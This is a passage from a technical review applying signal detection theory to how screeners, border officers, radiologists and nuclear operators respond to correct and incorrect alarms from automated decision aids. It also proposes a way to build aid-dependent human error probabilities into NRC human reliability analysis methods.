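| Yes to a bomb after an alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Yes to a harmless image after an alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Yes to a bomb after silence | 40% | 18% |
| Yes to a harmless image after silence | 9% | 3% |
| d' after an alarm | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| c after an alarm | +0.46 | +0.75 |
| d' after silence | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| c after silence | +0.80 | +1.40 |

The last four rows come from the usual formulas. For trays after an alarm, z(0.58) is 0.20 and z(0.13) is −1.13, so d' is 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33 and c is −½(0.20 − 1.13) = 0.46.

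Screeners responded to fewer correct alarms when the devices were inside bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to a stronger cry-wolf effect, which they think arises because correct alarms are harder to recognise in cluttered images. But d' after an alarm was almost the same for bags as for trays. The screeners with bags were stricter about accepting alarms, so they accepted fewer false alarms as well. The published confidence intervals are compatible with a true difference in d' of about 0.3 in either direction.

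This diagnosis also depends on the signal and noise curves being equally wide. If the signal curve were one and a half times as wide as the noise curve, d_a after silence would be 0.75 for trays and 0.40 for bags, a clear loss of sensitivity. The screeners' confidence ratings, collected after every answer, could show which assumption is right, but the researchers did not analyse them for this study.

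Screeners missed 60% of the bombs that the aid had missed in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues conclude that they relied too much on the absence of an alarm. However, they also missed 42% of the bombs that the aid had framed in trays and 54% of those in bags. Their criteria differed by only 0.34 between images with and without an alarm for trays, and by 0.65 for bags. If their unaided d' was about 1.2, the best difference would have been about 2.7, which gives shift ratios of 0.12 and 0.24. By this estimate, the screeners gave the aid too little weight. Most of their omission errors came from weak evidence combined with a strict criterion for rejecting any image.

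The figures for when the aid was silent are uncertain, because each group saw only four bombs without a frame, and X-ray experts had chosen which four. Screeners could also answer "NOT OK" because they suspected a gun or knife, so some of the false alarms were unrelated to explosives, and d' for bombs may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

The study shows the unaided group's rates only in a graph, so a full comparison is not possible. With trays, the aid increased bomb detection but nearly doubled the false alarm rate, as a more lenient criterion would. The aided group detected 53.5% of bombs overall and gave false alarms on 9.4% of harmless images, for a pooled d' of 1.40. If the unaided group had a 5% false alarm rate and a 40% hit rate, its d' would be the same, and the aid would have improved detection only by making screeners more willing to say yes. The unaided group saw the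 same trays, so the researchers could split its answers by where the frames would have been, but no unaided group saw the packed bags.

### How many alarms should a screener ignore?

Only 12 of the aid's 46 alarms were correct. For a screener with a d' of 1.3, the criterion that minimises errors after an alarm is about +0.8. The screeners with bags had a criterion of +0.75. Ignoring about half of the correct alarms was therefore close to the best policy if a missed bomb is no worse than a needless search.

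A missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. If it counted ten times as much, the best criterion after an alarm would be about −0.95 for the screeners with trays. They would then accept 95% of the correct alarms and 61% of the false ones. If a miss counted for even more, they should accept practically every alarm.

Huegli and colleagues recommend automatically sending every bag with an alarm to a secondary search, where staff test for traces of explosive or open the bag. Screeners would judge only the remaining bags on screen. The rates in the table allow an estimate of the effect, assuming that the secondary search finds every bomb and that screeners judge the other bags as before.

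| | Bombs detected | Harmless images sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener decides | 53.5% | 9.4% |
| Trays, every alarm searched | 85% | 18.2% |
| Bags, screener decides | 39% | 3.5% |
| Bags, every alarm searched | 79.5% | 12.8% |

The rule would double the detection of bombs in bags but also send three to four times as many harmless bags to a search. Pooled d' would rise from 1.53 to 1.96 because the rule stops screeners from overruling a detector that is better than they are at finding these bombs.

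### Alarms in the wrong place

An alarm can also be wrong about where the danger is. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied "miscues", in which the explosives aid framed a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife somewhere else. They analysed data from 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 bags. The aid detected 75% of bombs, had a false alarm rate of 7% and was right on 91% of bags. It gave every screener 32 wrong alarms. For one group these were all on harmless bags, for another they were all miscues, and a third group got 16 of each.

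The three groups of screeners detected between 90% and 93% of the bombs, compared with 75% for the aid alone. These bombs were not specially built into electronics, which may explain why screeners found them much more easily than the bombs in the 2022 experiment. If screeners had deferred to the aid whenever it raised no alarm, they would have detected fewer bombs.

Miscues reduced knife detection more, by about eight percentage points. The false alarm rate did not differ significantly between the groups. A lower hit rate with an unchanged false alarm rate means a lower d', as would happen if the frame drew screeners' attention away from the rest of the bag. A stricter criterion would have lowered both rates.

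However, the scoring makes this less certain. Screeners had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag, and the researchers counted a hit only if the click was on the real threat. A screener who clicked on the miscue would have rejected the bag but been scored as missing the knife. At an airport, that bag would go to a secondary search, where someone might find the knife. Analysts should therefore calculate separate hit rates for rejecting the bag and finding the threat.

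The experiment had no unaided group, and its false alarm rates appear only in a graph. The published numbers therefore show that knife detection was worse with miscues than with ordinary false alarms, but not whether either group did worse than it would have without an aid.

### Face matching with a recognition system

Border officers face a similar problem when they compare a traveller with a passport photograph after a computer has already given an answer. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five online experiments in which members of the British public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84, either with an aid or alone again. Half of the pairs were matches, which count as the signal. Between 38 and 53 people used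 each version of the aid.

The aid's answers came from a real recognition system, but that system made no errors on these photographs, so the researchers had to assign errors to it. In most versions they chose the pairs closest to the system's threshold, and in the last experiment they chose pairs that people found either very easy or very hard.

The table gives the average d' of each aided group. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, assuming independent errors. They show what people would have achieved by settling disagreements with a coin flip and by using the best criterion after each answer.

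| Aid's accuracy | Aid's d' | Unaided d' | Aided d' | Coin flip | Best criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 3.96 | 1.67 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 3.99 |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | 3.96 | 1.63 | 2.52 | 2.39 | 3.99 |
| 92.9% | 2.93 | 1.70 | 2.28 | 2.21 | 3.08 |
| 92.9%, accuracy not disclosed | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 3.03 |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | 2.62 | 1.58 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.78 |
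| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | 2.62 | 1.67 | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2.82 |
| 54.8% | 0.24 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| 54.8%, accuracy not disclosed | 0.24 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 0.86 | 1.58 |

With every accurate aid, people did better than they had alone but worse than the aid. Their scores were close to those expected from a coin-flip strategy. In 2024, Bartlett and colleagues fitted a hierarchical signal detection model to the same data and similarly found that aided performance was closest to the least efficient strategies they tested. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, by Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, also compared people with several models of joint decisions, and it replicated earlier findings that people use aids poorly. The cause of the shortfall cannot be inferred from its size.

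Results with the 54.8%-accurate aid show that people were not literally flipping a coin to choose between their own judgment and the aid's. Doing so would have cut their d' to about 0.8, but it stayed near 1.5. They gave this aid little weight even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" trials.

### Did the face-matching aid shift the criterion?

In the first experiment, the average criterion was +0.36 in the first half and +0.20 in the second, so people became more willing to answer "same". The change was no larger with the aid than without it. Together with the average d', these criteria imply that people using the aid answered "same" for 68% of matches and 12% of mismatches in the first half, and for 83% and 9% in the second. These rates are approximate because Carragher and Hancock averaged the criterion over the aided and unaided groups.

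The aid may still have affected the criterion. It answered "same" and "different" equally often, so if people became more lenient after one answer and stricter after the other, the two shifts would cancel in the average, as they do in the running example. The paper's main text does not give the hit and false alarm rates after each answer, which are needed to calculate the within-output d' and c, but an analyst could calculate both from the public data.

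The paper reports how accuracy changed on individual pairs, which helps narrow down the cause. In the last experiment, one aid was wrong on easy pairs, which about 96% of people had judged correctly without an aid, and the other was wrong on hard pairs, which only about 45% had judged correctly. The aid's wrong answers reduced accuracy more on the hard pairs.

The larger loss on hard pairs is the opposite of what blind acceptance would produce. Someone who accepted 40% of the aid's answers without looking would lose about 38 percentage points on easy pairs and 18 on hard ones, because there is more accuracy to lose on easy pairs. Moving the criterion by 0.63 would instead lose about 9 points on easy pairs and 22 on hard ones. The results favour a shifted criterion, or a habit of deferring mainly when unsure, over deferring at a constant rate. They do not show whether people also examined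 the faces less carefully.

Carragher and Hancock also describe an experiment by Howard and colleagues in which a computer gave the correct answer for six of 12 face pairs. People's similarity ratings moved towards the computer's answer whether or not it was correct. A shifted criterion would produce this result too, although a change in ratings alone does not rule out a loss of sensitivity.

### Reading a medical study of AI assistance

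Medical researchers usually report "sensitivity", which here means the hit rate rather than d', and "specificity", which is the correct rejection rate. Studies of doctors reading images with AI advice may report both figures separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. An analyst can use those four figures to calculate d' and c after each AI output, but must first regroup them by output.

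| Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity when the AI is right | Hit rate after an alarm |
| Specificity when the AI is wrong | 100% minus the false alarm rate after an alarm |
| Sensitivity when the AI is wrong | Hit rate after silence |
| Specificity when the AI is right | 100% minus the false alarm rate after silence |

Calculating one d' for the cases where the AI was right and another for those where it was wrong makes a shift in the operator's criterion look like a change in d'. In the running example, the operator's d' is 1.98 after both an alarm and silence. But sensitivity and specificity are both 94.7% when the aid is right and 64.2% when it is wrong, which would give d' values of 3.24 and 0.73. An analyst might then report that wrong advice had destroyed the operator's ability to discriminate. The error comes from combining hits after an alarm with correct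 rejections after silence, where the operator uses a different criterion.

The study also needs an unaided baseline on the same images, as with any aid. If a study reports only overall sensitivity and specificity with and without AI, the analyst can calculate pooled d' and c but cannot tell how readers responded to each AI output.

### Computer prompts on mammograms

Computer-aided detection systems for mammography mark places on the image that might be cancer. In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton studied the effects of incorrect prompts. According to Huegli and colleagues, radiologists benefited from prompts that marked a cancer correctly, but less so when the prompt was in the wrong place.

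Either cause of error could explain this result. Radiologists may have searched the unmarked tissue less thoroughly, which would lower d' for cancers there. Or they may have searched it just as well but required stronger evidence because the computer had not marked it. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst would need to know how often the same radiologists raised false alarms about unmarked tissue with and without the prompts.

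Some evidence suggests that people search less thoroughly with a decision aid. Huegli and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in which people mainly inspected the marked areas. If people never look at part of an image, changing their criterion cannot help them find a cancer there.

The laboratory experiments with simulated mammograms and rare cancers, described earlier, also suggest that searching matters. People who searched before using the marks missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms. If the false alarm rate was the same in both experiments, the fall in misses from 32% to 21% corresponds to a gain in d' of 0.34.

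As with the knives in the miscued bags, the results depend on the scoring method. A radiologist might miss a patient's cancer but recall the patient because of a harmless spot elsewhere that the computer marked. This counts as a hit when scored by patient, but as a miss and a false alarm when scored by location. The same answers can therefore give different values of d'.

### Averages can hide gains and losses

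An aid can help weak readers and harm strong ones without changing the group's average. Suppose one reader has d' = 1, another has d' = 3, and both use an unbiased aid with d' = 1, which is right 69% of the time. Half the cases contain a signal, and the readers' errors are independent of the aid's. Each reader moves the criterion to −1.1 after an alarm and to +1.1 when there is no alarm.

| | Error rate alone | Error rate with the aid | Best criterion after alarm / silence |
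|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader (d' = 1) | 30.9% | 26.2% | ∓0.81 |
| Strong reader (d' = 3) | 6.7% | 11.0% | ∓0.27 |
| Average | 18.8% | 18.6% | |

The aid prevented about 47 errors per 1,000 cases for the weak reader and caused about 43 for the strong one, so the average alone would show almost no effect. Neither reader's sensitivity changed. The strong reader made more errors because they moved their criterion four times as far as they should have.

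Some research suggests that less skilled people gain more from decision aids. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives with an adjustable aid, and the students benefited more.

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the gain from the aid was almost unrelated to unaided ability (a correlation of −0.11). This is surprising because the aid was 97.6% accurate, so anyone who used it well would have reached a d' of about 4, and the weakest participants should have gained the most. Among participants given the aid, the standard deviation of d' rose from 0.62 without it to 0.91 with it, while in the control group it stayed at 0.66. People evidently differed in how well they used the aid, and those differences did not simply reflect their face-matching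 ability.

Reader studies should report each person's results with and without the aid. Grouping people by their unaided score is less reliable, because some will have scored low by chance and will appear to improve when retested. An unaided control group shows how much improvement to expect without the aid.

### When the targets are rarer in practice

Researchers often add extra signals or aid errors to a test to have enough of each to analyse. In the 2022 baggage experiment, 4.2% of images contained a bomb. Real threats are extremely rare at checkpoints. Airports raise the apparent rate of prohibited items to about 2–4% by inserting stored images of them into X-ray images of real bags and by sending testers through with fake items.

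If one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb, fewer than one in 1,000 of the same aid's alarms would be correct, compared with 12 of 46 in the experiment. If misses and false alarms were still weighted as they were in the experiment, the best criterion for a screener with d' = 1.3 would be 4.7 standard deviations stricter, and the screener would in effect ignore every alarm. But a real attack has very different consequences from an error in a test, so the criterion that screeners used in the experiment is a poor guide to the one they use at work.

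Face-matching experiments have a similar problem. In the experiments, the aid's "same" and "different" answers were equally reliable, but at a border they could differ greatly. Carragher and Hancock report that the European border agency requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches and to reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose a system is exactly at those limits and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor. About 98% of its "different" answers would be wrong, but only about one in a million of its "same" answers would be. An officer would have good reason to doubt a "different" answer and almost never question a "same" answer. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) studies an aid when mismatches are rare, which is closer to border control.

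Adding aid errors also gives people a reason to rely less on the aid, and the added errors may not resemble real ones. Carragher and Hancock had to invent every error their aid made. If a real system fails mainly on blurred photographs, officers may have much weaker evidence for detecting its errors than the participants had.

Sensitivity is more likely than the criterion to carry over from a test to the workplace, provided the cases are equally difficult and people examine them with the same care. An analyst can therefore estimate d' from an enriched test and the criterion from records of normal work. Airports could do this with the threat images they already project, by recording screeners' answers separately for bags with and without an alarm. The aid would have to process the projected threats as it would real ones, and the criterion would still reflect a threat rate of a few per cent.

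## Building human error probabilities that change with aid accuracy

Risk analysts often need error probabilities before an aid goes into service, or after an update has changed its accuracy. An analyst who has measured an operator's sensitivity and criterion shift with one aid can use the contingent criterion model to predict that operator's errors with another. The procedure below is a proposal rather than an established method, and an analyst would have to validate it before relying on it in a safety case.

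### Four error probabilities

The analyst starts with the aid's hit rate H and false alarm rate F, and with the operator's unaided criterion c₀, within-output d' and shift ratio k. With L as the likelihood ratio of the aid's output, H/F for an alarm and (1 − H)/(1 − F) for silence, the operator's predicted criterion is

c = c₀ − k × ln L / d'

A k of 1 gives the best criteria only if c₀ already suits the base rate and the costs. Each criterion gives two error probabilities, one for signals and one for noise. In the table, p is the base rate.

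| True state | Aid | Operator's error | Chance of the error | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alarm | Says no | Φ(c after alarm − d'/2) | p × H |
| Signal | Silence | Says no (omission) | Φ(c after silence − d'/2) | p × (1 − H) |
| Noise | Alarm | Says yes (commission) | Φ(−c after alarm − d'/2) | (1 − p) × F |
| Noise | Silence | Says yes | Φ(−c after silence − d'/2) | (1 − p) × (1 − F) |

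The total error rate is the sum of each chance of error multiplied by its share of cases. Many risk assessments start from an accident that is already under way, so the signal is always present. Only the first two rows matter in those assessments, with weights of H and 1 − H.

### One operator with three aids

Suppose signals and noise are equally common, and an operator has d' = 2, no bias and a k of 0.47, the value from Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment. With an unbiased aid that is 96% accurate, L is 24 after an alarm, so the operator's criterion is −0.47 × 3.18/2, or −0.75. The operator accepts Φ(−0.25), or 40%, of false alarms and rejects Φ(−1.75), or 4%, of correct alarms. By symmetry, the same rates apply when the aid is silent. The total error rate is 0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 4%, or about 5.5%.

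| Aid accuracy | Criterion after alarm / silence | Follows the aid when it is wrong | Overrides the aid when it is right | Omission and commission errors per 1,000 cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ∓0.10 | 18% | 13.7% | 73 | 15.5% |
| 85% | ∓0.41 | 28% | 8.0% | 42 | 10.9% |
| 96% | ∓0.75 | 40% | 4.0% | 16 | 5.5% |

A single fixed HEP cannot describe this operator. As the aid's accuracy rises from 60% to 96%, the operator's chance of following it when it is wrong more than doubles from 18%, while the total error rate falls by almost two-thirds from 15.5%. An analyst who applied the 18% to the best aid would predict seven omission and commission errors per 1,000 cases instead of 16. Applying the 15.5% would overstate the operator's total errors almost threefold.

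In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on using AI to review nuclear safety evidence, Stein (2026) argues that the important question is whether anyone will catch the AI's error when it makes one. For this operator, the share of the aid's errors caught falls from 82% to 60% as the aid becomes more accurate. But an organisation choosing between the aids should still prefer the 96% one, because it makes far fewer errors.

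The prediction also depends heavily on the operator's unaided criterion, c₀. If signals are rare at work and c₀ is +1 instead of 0, then with the same d', k and 96% aid, the operator is predicted to reject 23% of correct alarms and miss 77% of the signals that the aid misses. This raises the predicted chance of missing a real event from 5.5% to 25%. An analyst who takes c₀ from a test in which half the cases contain signals could therefore underestimate that chance by a factor of more than four.

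### Carrying the uncertainty through

The inputs are estimates, and the analyst can carry their uncertainty into the HEPs by simulation. A hierarchical model fitted to the operator data produces thousands of plausible combinations of d', c₀ and k, and running the procedure on each one gives a spread of values for every HEP. The analyst should keep the values in each combination together, because an error in d' also affects the estimate of k.

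Suppose d' has a standard error of 0.2, k has a standard error of 0.1, and the two estimation errors are independent. With the 96% accurate aid, the chance of following a wrong aid could then range from about 24% to 58%, the chance of overriding a correct one from 2% to 8%, and the total error rate from about 4% to 9%.

The aid's own rates are uncertain too. If the aid missed 20 of 500 signals in a supplier's test, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%. This uncertainty carries into the result because the miss rate determines both how often the operator faces a silent failure and how far the criterion should move.

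### If the aid also makes the operator less careful

Suppose the 96% aid leads the same operator to examine the evidence less carefully, so that d' falls to 1 while the criteria stay at −0.75 and +0.75. The operator then follows a wrong aid 60% of the time instead of 40%, and total error rises from 5.5% to 12.5%.

Most of the additional errors occur when the aid is right. The operator overrides 10.6% of its correct judgments instead of 4%, which adds about 63 errors per 1,000 cases. Following the aid's mistakes more often adds only eight. A risk model that included the operator only when the aid failed would miss the 63 or so errors that come from overriding correct judgments.

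Holding the criteria fixed is an important assumption. The best criterion for an operator with d' = 1 is twice as far from zero, so the same shift now corresponds to a k of 0.24. If the analyst instead kept k at 0.47, the criteria would move to about −1.49 and +1.49. The operator would follow a wrong aid 84% of the time, but total error would be 5.6%, almost the same as before the loss of sensitivity. This would mean the operator noticed that their own evidence was weaker and relied on the aid more. The experiments with harder tasks suggest that people don't make enough of this adjustment, so fixed criteria are the more cautious assumption.

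### Why k must vary with accuracy

The table of three aids used the same k for each, but people's actual criterion shift may not grow in proportion to the best one, which increases without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. For k to stay at 0.47, the operator would have to treat the 60%, 85% and 96% aids as if they were 55%, 69% and 82% accurate.

People might instead move the criterion by a fixed amount for any aid they consider reasonably good. With a 93% aid, a k of 0.47 corresponds to a shift of 0.62 each way. In an experiment with that aid alone, an operator who always moved by 0.62 would look the same as one with a constant k, but the two would make different errors with other aids.

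| Aid accuracy | k if the shift is always 0.62 | Follows a wrong aid | Total error | Total error if k is always 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 35% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| 85% | 0.71 | 35% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 96% | 0.39 | 35% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

With the fixed shift, the 60% aid would raise the operator's error rate above the unaided 15.9%. People in fact used such an aid almost as well as possible, which counts against a fixed shift of this size. But this does not establish that k stays at 0.47, because total error barely depends on k when the aid is weak. With a 60% aid, any k between 0 and 2 gives a total error between 15.4% and 15.9%, while the chance of following a wrong aid ranges from 16% to 28%. The evidence that people use aids less efficiently as accuracy rises is another reason not to use the same k at every accuracy.

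The analyst should measure operators' criteria with at least two aids, ideally one less accurate and one more accurate than the aid of interest. For intermediate accuracies, the analyst can interpolate the criterion against the log odds that the aid is correct, because the optimal criterion changes linearly on that scale. If operators know only that an updated aid is "improved", the best guess may be that their criteria have not changed.

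### How the NRC calculates an HEP

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses human reliability analysis to include operator errors in its models of reactor accidents. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes its current method. Analysts break an operator's action into critical tasks and consider how each could fail: in detecting information, understanding it, deciding, carrying out the action, or coordinating with other teams. The method does not use d' or c.

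For each kind of failure, the analyst looks up a base HEP for three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The three values combine as

base HEP = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)

If none of the three causes difficulty, the base HEP takes a minimum value, which is 1 in 10,000 for detection and execution and 1 in 1,000 for the other three kinds of failure. Seventeen further factors, such as training, fatigue and the design of the controls, can then raise the figure. Each has a weight w, which is the error rate with the factor present divided by the rate without it:

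HEP = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor

The recovery factor is 1 unless operators have a specific way to notice and correct the error in time. The method then combines the HEPs for all the tasks with the chance that the whole action takes longer than the time available. An operator who double-checks every alarm may therefore lower the HEPs but raise the chance of running out of time, which d' and c do not measure.

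An unreliable aid fits most naturally under information reliability. For failures of understanding and decision-making, the base HEP is 0.01 if operators know that a source may be temporarily unreliable, and 0.3 if key information is misleading. The method also gives understanding a weight of 2 if people cannot predict an automated system's behaviour, and another 2 if its ways of failing are not apparent. An unclear division of work between person and automation has a weight of 9 for carrying out an action.

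With a base HEP of 0.1, the two weights of 2 add up to a multiplier of 3 and an HEP of 0.3. Multiplying them would give 0.4. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review for the NRC, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence on which is right. Papers that tested this favoured adding, but most of the developers they interviewed thought the factors affect one another, which could justify multiplying. None of the other methods they reviewed with developers made a comparable distinction between base factors and modifiers. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time.

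Having a second person review the operator's answer may justify only a small recovery factor. With the 96% aid, the operator in the main example follows 40% of the aid's errors. A reviewer with the same d' and criteria but independent evidence would also follow 40%, so both would be wrong on 16% of the aid's errors and the recovery factor would be 2.5. If the random variation in their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on 24% and the factor falls to 1.7. NRC warns that recovery is less likely when it relies on the same context as the original error, and that the base HEPs already include some self-checking and peer-checking. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

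Simulator data are also evidence against large recovery factors. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, examined data from Korean operators in fully digital control rooms. Self-checking and peer-checking together failed to correct 44% of errors in gathering and reporting information, 73% of errors in planning and giving instructions, and 87% of errors in carrying out actions. These percentages correspond to recovery factors of about 2.3, 1.4 and 1.1.

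### Separate branches or a single weight?

An analyst could add the aid to such a method in two ways. One is to split the event tree, the diagram risk analysts use to trace how an accident develops, into a branch where the aid is right and a branch where it is wrong, each with its own HEP. The other is to keep one HEP for the task and multiply it by a weight that depends on the aid's accuracy.

The next table expresses the main example's results as multiples of the operator's unaided error rate of 15.9%.

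| | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the aid is right | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| When the aid is wrong | 1.15 | 1.74 | 2.52 |
| Over all cases | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

A single weight has to use the bottom row, which doesn't show the opposite trends in the rows above it. A single weight also doesn't fit IDHEAS-ECA as it stands. An aid that reduces errors would need a weight below 1, but NRC treats each factor as either neutral or harmful and represents good conditions by removing harmful factors.

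The weight also depends on the operator's sensitivity. With criteria of −0.75 and +0.75, an operator with d' = 2 is 2.5 times as likely to err when the aid is wrong as when working without it. The multiple is 1.9 for an operator with d' = 1 and 4.6 for one with d' = 4. An analyst who applied the 2.5 from one group to a more skilled group would therefore understate how much a wrong aid multiplies their errors.

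The method's software lets analysts rate some factors from 1 to 10 and interpolates linearly between known points. Linear interpolation on accuracy, using the results for the 60% and 96% accurate aids, would put the chance of following an 85% accurate aid when it is wrong at 33%. The model's figure is 28%, and interpolating on the log odds of accuracy gives 29%.

Separate branches avoid most of these difficulties. The tree first divides 1,000 real events into 960 that the 96% aid detects and 40 that it misses. The operator rejects 39 of the correct alarms and misses 16 of the 40 other events, for a total of 55 missed events. The tree shows that most missed events follow a correct alarm, so a designer may gain more by making alarms convincing than by warning operators that a silent aid may have missed an event. Later branches can also differ, because a rejected alarm stays in the record, where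 the next shift can find it.

Each branch's HEP, as well as its weight, needs to change with the aid's accuracy. If an analyst used IDHEAS-ECA's 0.001 when the aid was right and 0.3 when it was wrong, total error for the three aids would be 12.1%, 4.6% and 1.3%. The downward trend would be right, but the chance of following a wrong aid would stay at 30% however reliable the aid became. A single weight is adequate for rough screening when only the total matters and nothing else in the accident depends on whether the aid failed.

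### What the NRC's data show about wrong information

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles the error rates behind these base values and weights. The draft, with data up to June 2020, includes a simulator study by Sarter and colleagues in which pilots handled ice on the aircraft under time pressure. The pilots failed to prevent early buffet, the shaking that can precede a stall, in 7.9% of cases with a timely and accurate status display, 20.6% without the display, and 73.6% with inaccurate information on it. The summary text calls these outcomes stalls, but the tables label them early buffet and give a separate stall rate of 89% with inaccurate information.

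The draft describes the display as 30% inaccurate but doesn't make clear whether the 73.6% failure rate covers only the cases where the display was wrong or all cases with that display. The first reading is more likely, because if pilots still failed 7.9% of the time when the display was right, their overall failure rate could not exceed 36%, even if they failed every time it was wrong. On that reading, the overall rate with the display would be 0.7 × 7.9% + 0.3 × 73.6%, or 28%, which is worse than having no display. The display would help only if it was wrong less than about 19% of the time.

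That break-even point assumes that pilots would treat a more accurate display the same way. Under the contingent criterion model, they would follow both its errors and its correct information more often. Pilots' knowledge of the display also seems to matter. Another icing entry in the draft lists a stall rate of 64% when pilots did not know that the information was inaccurate, and 36% when they had been told about the trend in its inaccuracy. The entries don't separate d' from the criterion, so they cannot show whether the informed pilots looked harder or trusted the display less.

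An air traffic control study in the draft provides error rates closer to those needed for the branches. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, controllers chose incorrectly in 5% of cases when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. A visual display that made the aid easier to understand reduced these rates to 2.5% and 10%. Weighting the two branches by 80% and 20% gives overall error rates of 10% without the display and 4% with it. The draft separately lists overall rates of 11% and 6%, close enough to suggest that the branches capture most of what happened.

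Workload can affect an HEP more than the aid's accuracy does. In an experiment that Xing and colleagues list, people who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks missed 67% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 18% when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they missed 3% in either condition. An HEP for a wrong aid could therefore be off by a factor of about 20 if it leaves out the operator's other work.

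Trained nuclear operators did far better with misleading information than the pilots did. In simulator training, they made diagnostic errors in three of 61 cases with misleading information (4.9%) and 25 of 2,552 without it (1%). With only three errors, the true rate for misleading information could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The operators' tasks also differed from the pilots', and the cases with or without misleading information may have involved other difficulties.

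Park and colleagues tested for an effect of automation by having professional operators and students start up a reactor in a simplified simulator, with either automatic or manual controls. In a logistic regression covering both groups, the odds of error were 2.65 times as high on automation-related tasks as on manual ones. The ratio was 4.12 for students and 1.68 for professionals. The combined and student results were significant only at the 10% level, and the result for professionals was not significant. These odds ratios approximate ratios of HEPs only if errors were rare.

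These ratios should not serve as weights for a fallible aid, because the automation moved the control rods rather than giving the operators a judgment that might be wrong. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the rods moved automatically, even though the reactor would shut down if the temperature went above 399°C. This is evidence that automation can draw attention away from other tasks, which might lower d' for an operator with a decision aid.

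In 2019, NRC staff used their judgment to combine these varied results by hand into one set of tables. They relied most on data from nuclear operations and simulators, then on data from other industries, then on laboratory experiments, and least on expert estimates. Where studies showed a harmful effect but gave no usable error rates, the staff entered a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. Anyone taking values from the draft should check them against the NRC's later *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

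### Very small probabilities and trained crews

The model's predictions are least reliable for the small probabilities that matter most in safety work. An unbiased operator would need a d' of about 7.4 to reach the method's minimum HEP of 1 in 10,000 for detection, but most of the experiments on aids involved people with a d' of about 2. Predictions at such a high d' depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the evidence. If the evidence followed a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one but has heavier tails, an operator with d' = 2 would err on 14% of cases instead of 16%. At d' = 7.4, the error rate would be about 12 times the rate under a normal distribution.

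Differences between people have a similar effect. If operators' d' averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1, their average unaided error rate is about 1.7 in 10,000. Putting the average d' into the formula gives only 0.3 in 10,000, because the weaker operators contribute most of the errors. Lapses also set a minimum error rate. An operator who fails to look at one case in 200, and accepts the aid's report in those cases, will follow at least 0.5% of its errors however clear the evidence is.

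The analyst should therefore add a lapse rate to the model and avoid claiming an HEP much smaller than the data can support. If operators make no errors in N trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/N. Showing that operators follow a wrong aid less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 errors by the aid, or 75,000 cases if the aid is 96% accurate.

Error rates from students are also a poor starting point for trained crews. An analyst can instead estimate d' from the crew's own unaided error rate. A rate of 1%, like the nuclear operators' rate without misleading information, corresponds to a d' of about 4.7. With a 96% aid and a k of 0.47, the model predicts that such a crew would follow 2.2% of the aid's errors, or 5.8% if the crew instead moved the criterion by 0.75 each way. Both figures are compatible with the three errors in 61 cases, so those data are a weak test of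 the model, even setting aside the difference between a yes-or-no judgment and a diagnosis.

### Shared faults and changes to the aid

The procedure assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, but a shared sensor can make this false. Suppose half of the 96% aid's misses come from a faulty sensor that also makes the operator's display look normal. The operator will miss nearly all of those signals and 40% of the other signals the aid misses, so the omission rate rises from 40% to 70%. Multiplying the aid's miss rate by a general HEP leaves out this dependence, but an event tree can include it by putting the sensor first and the aid and operator on later branches.

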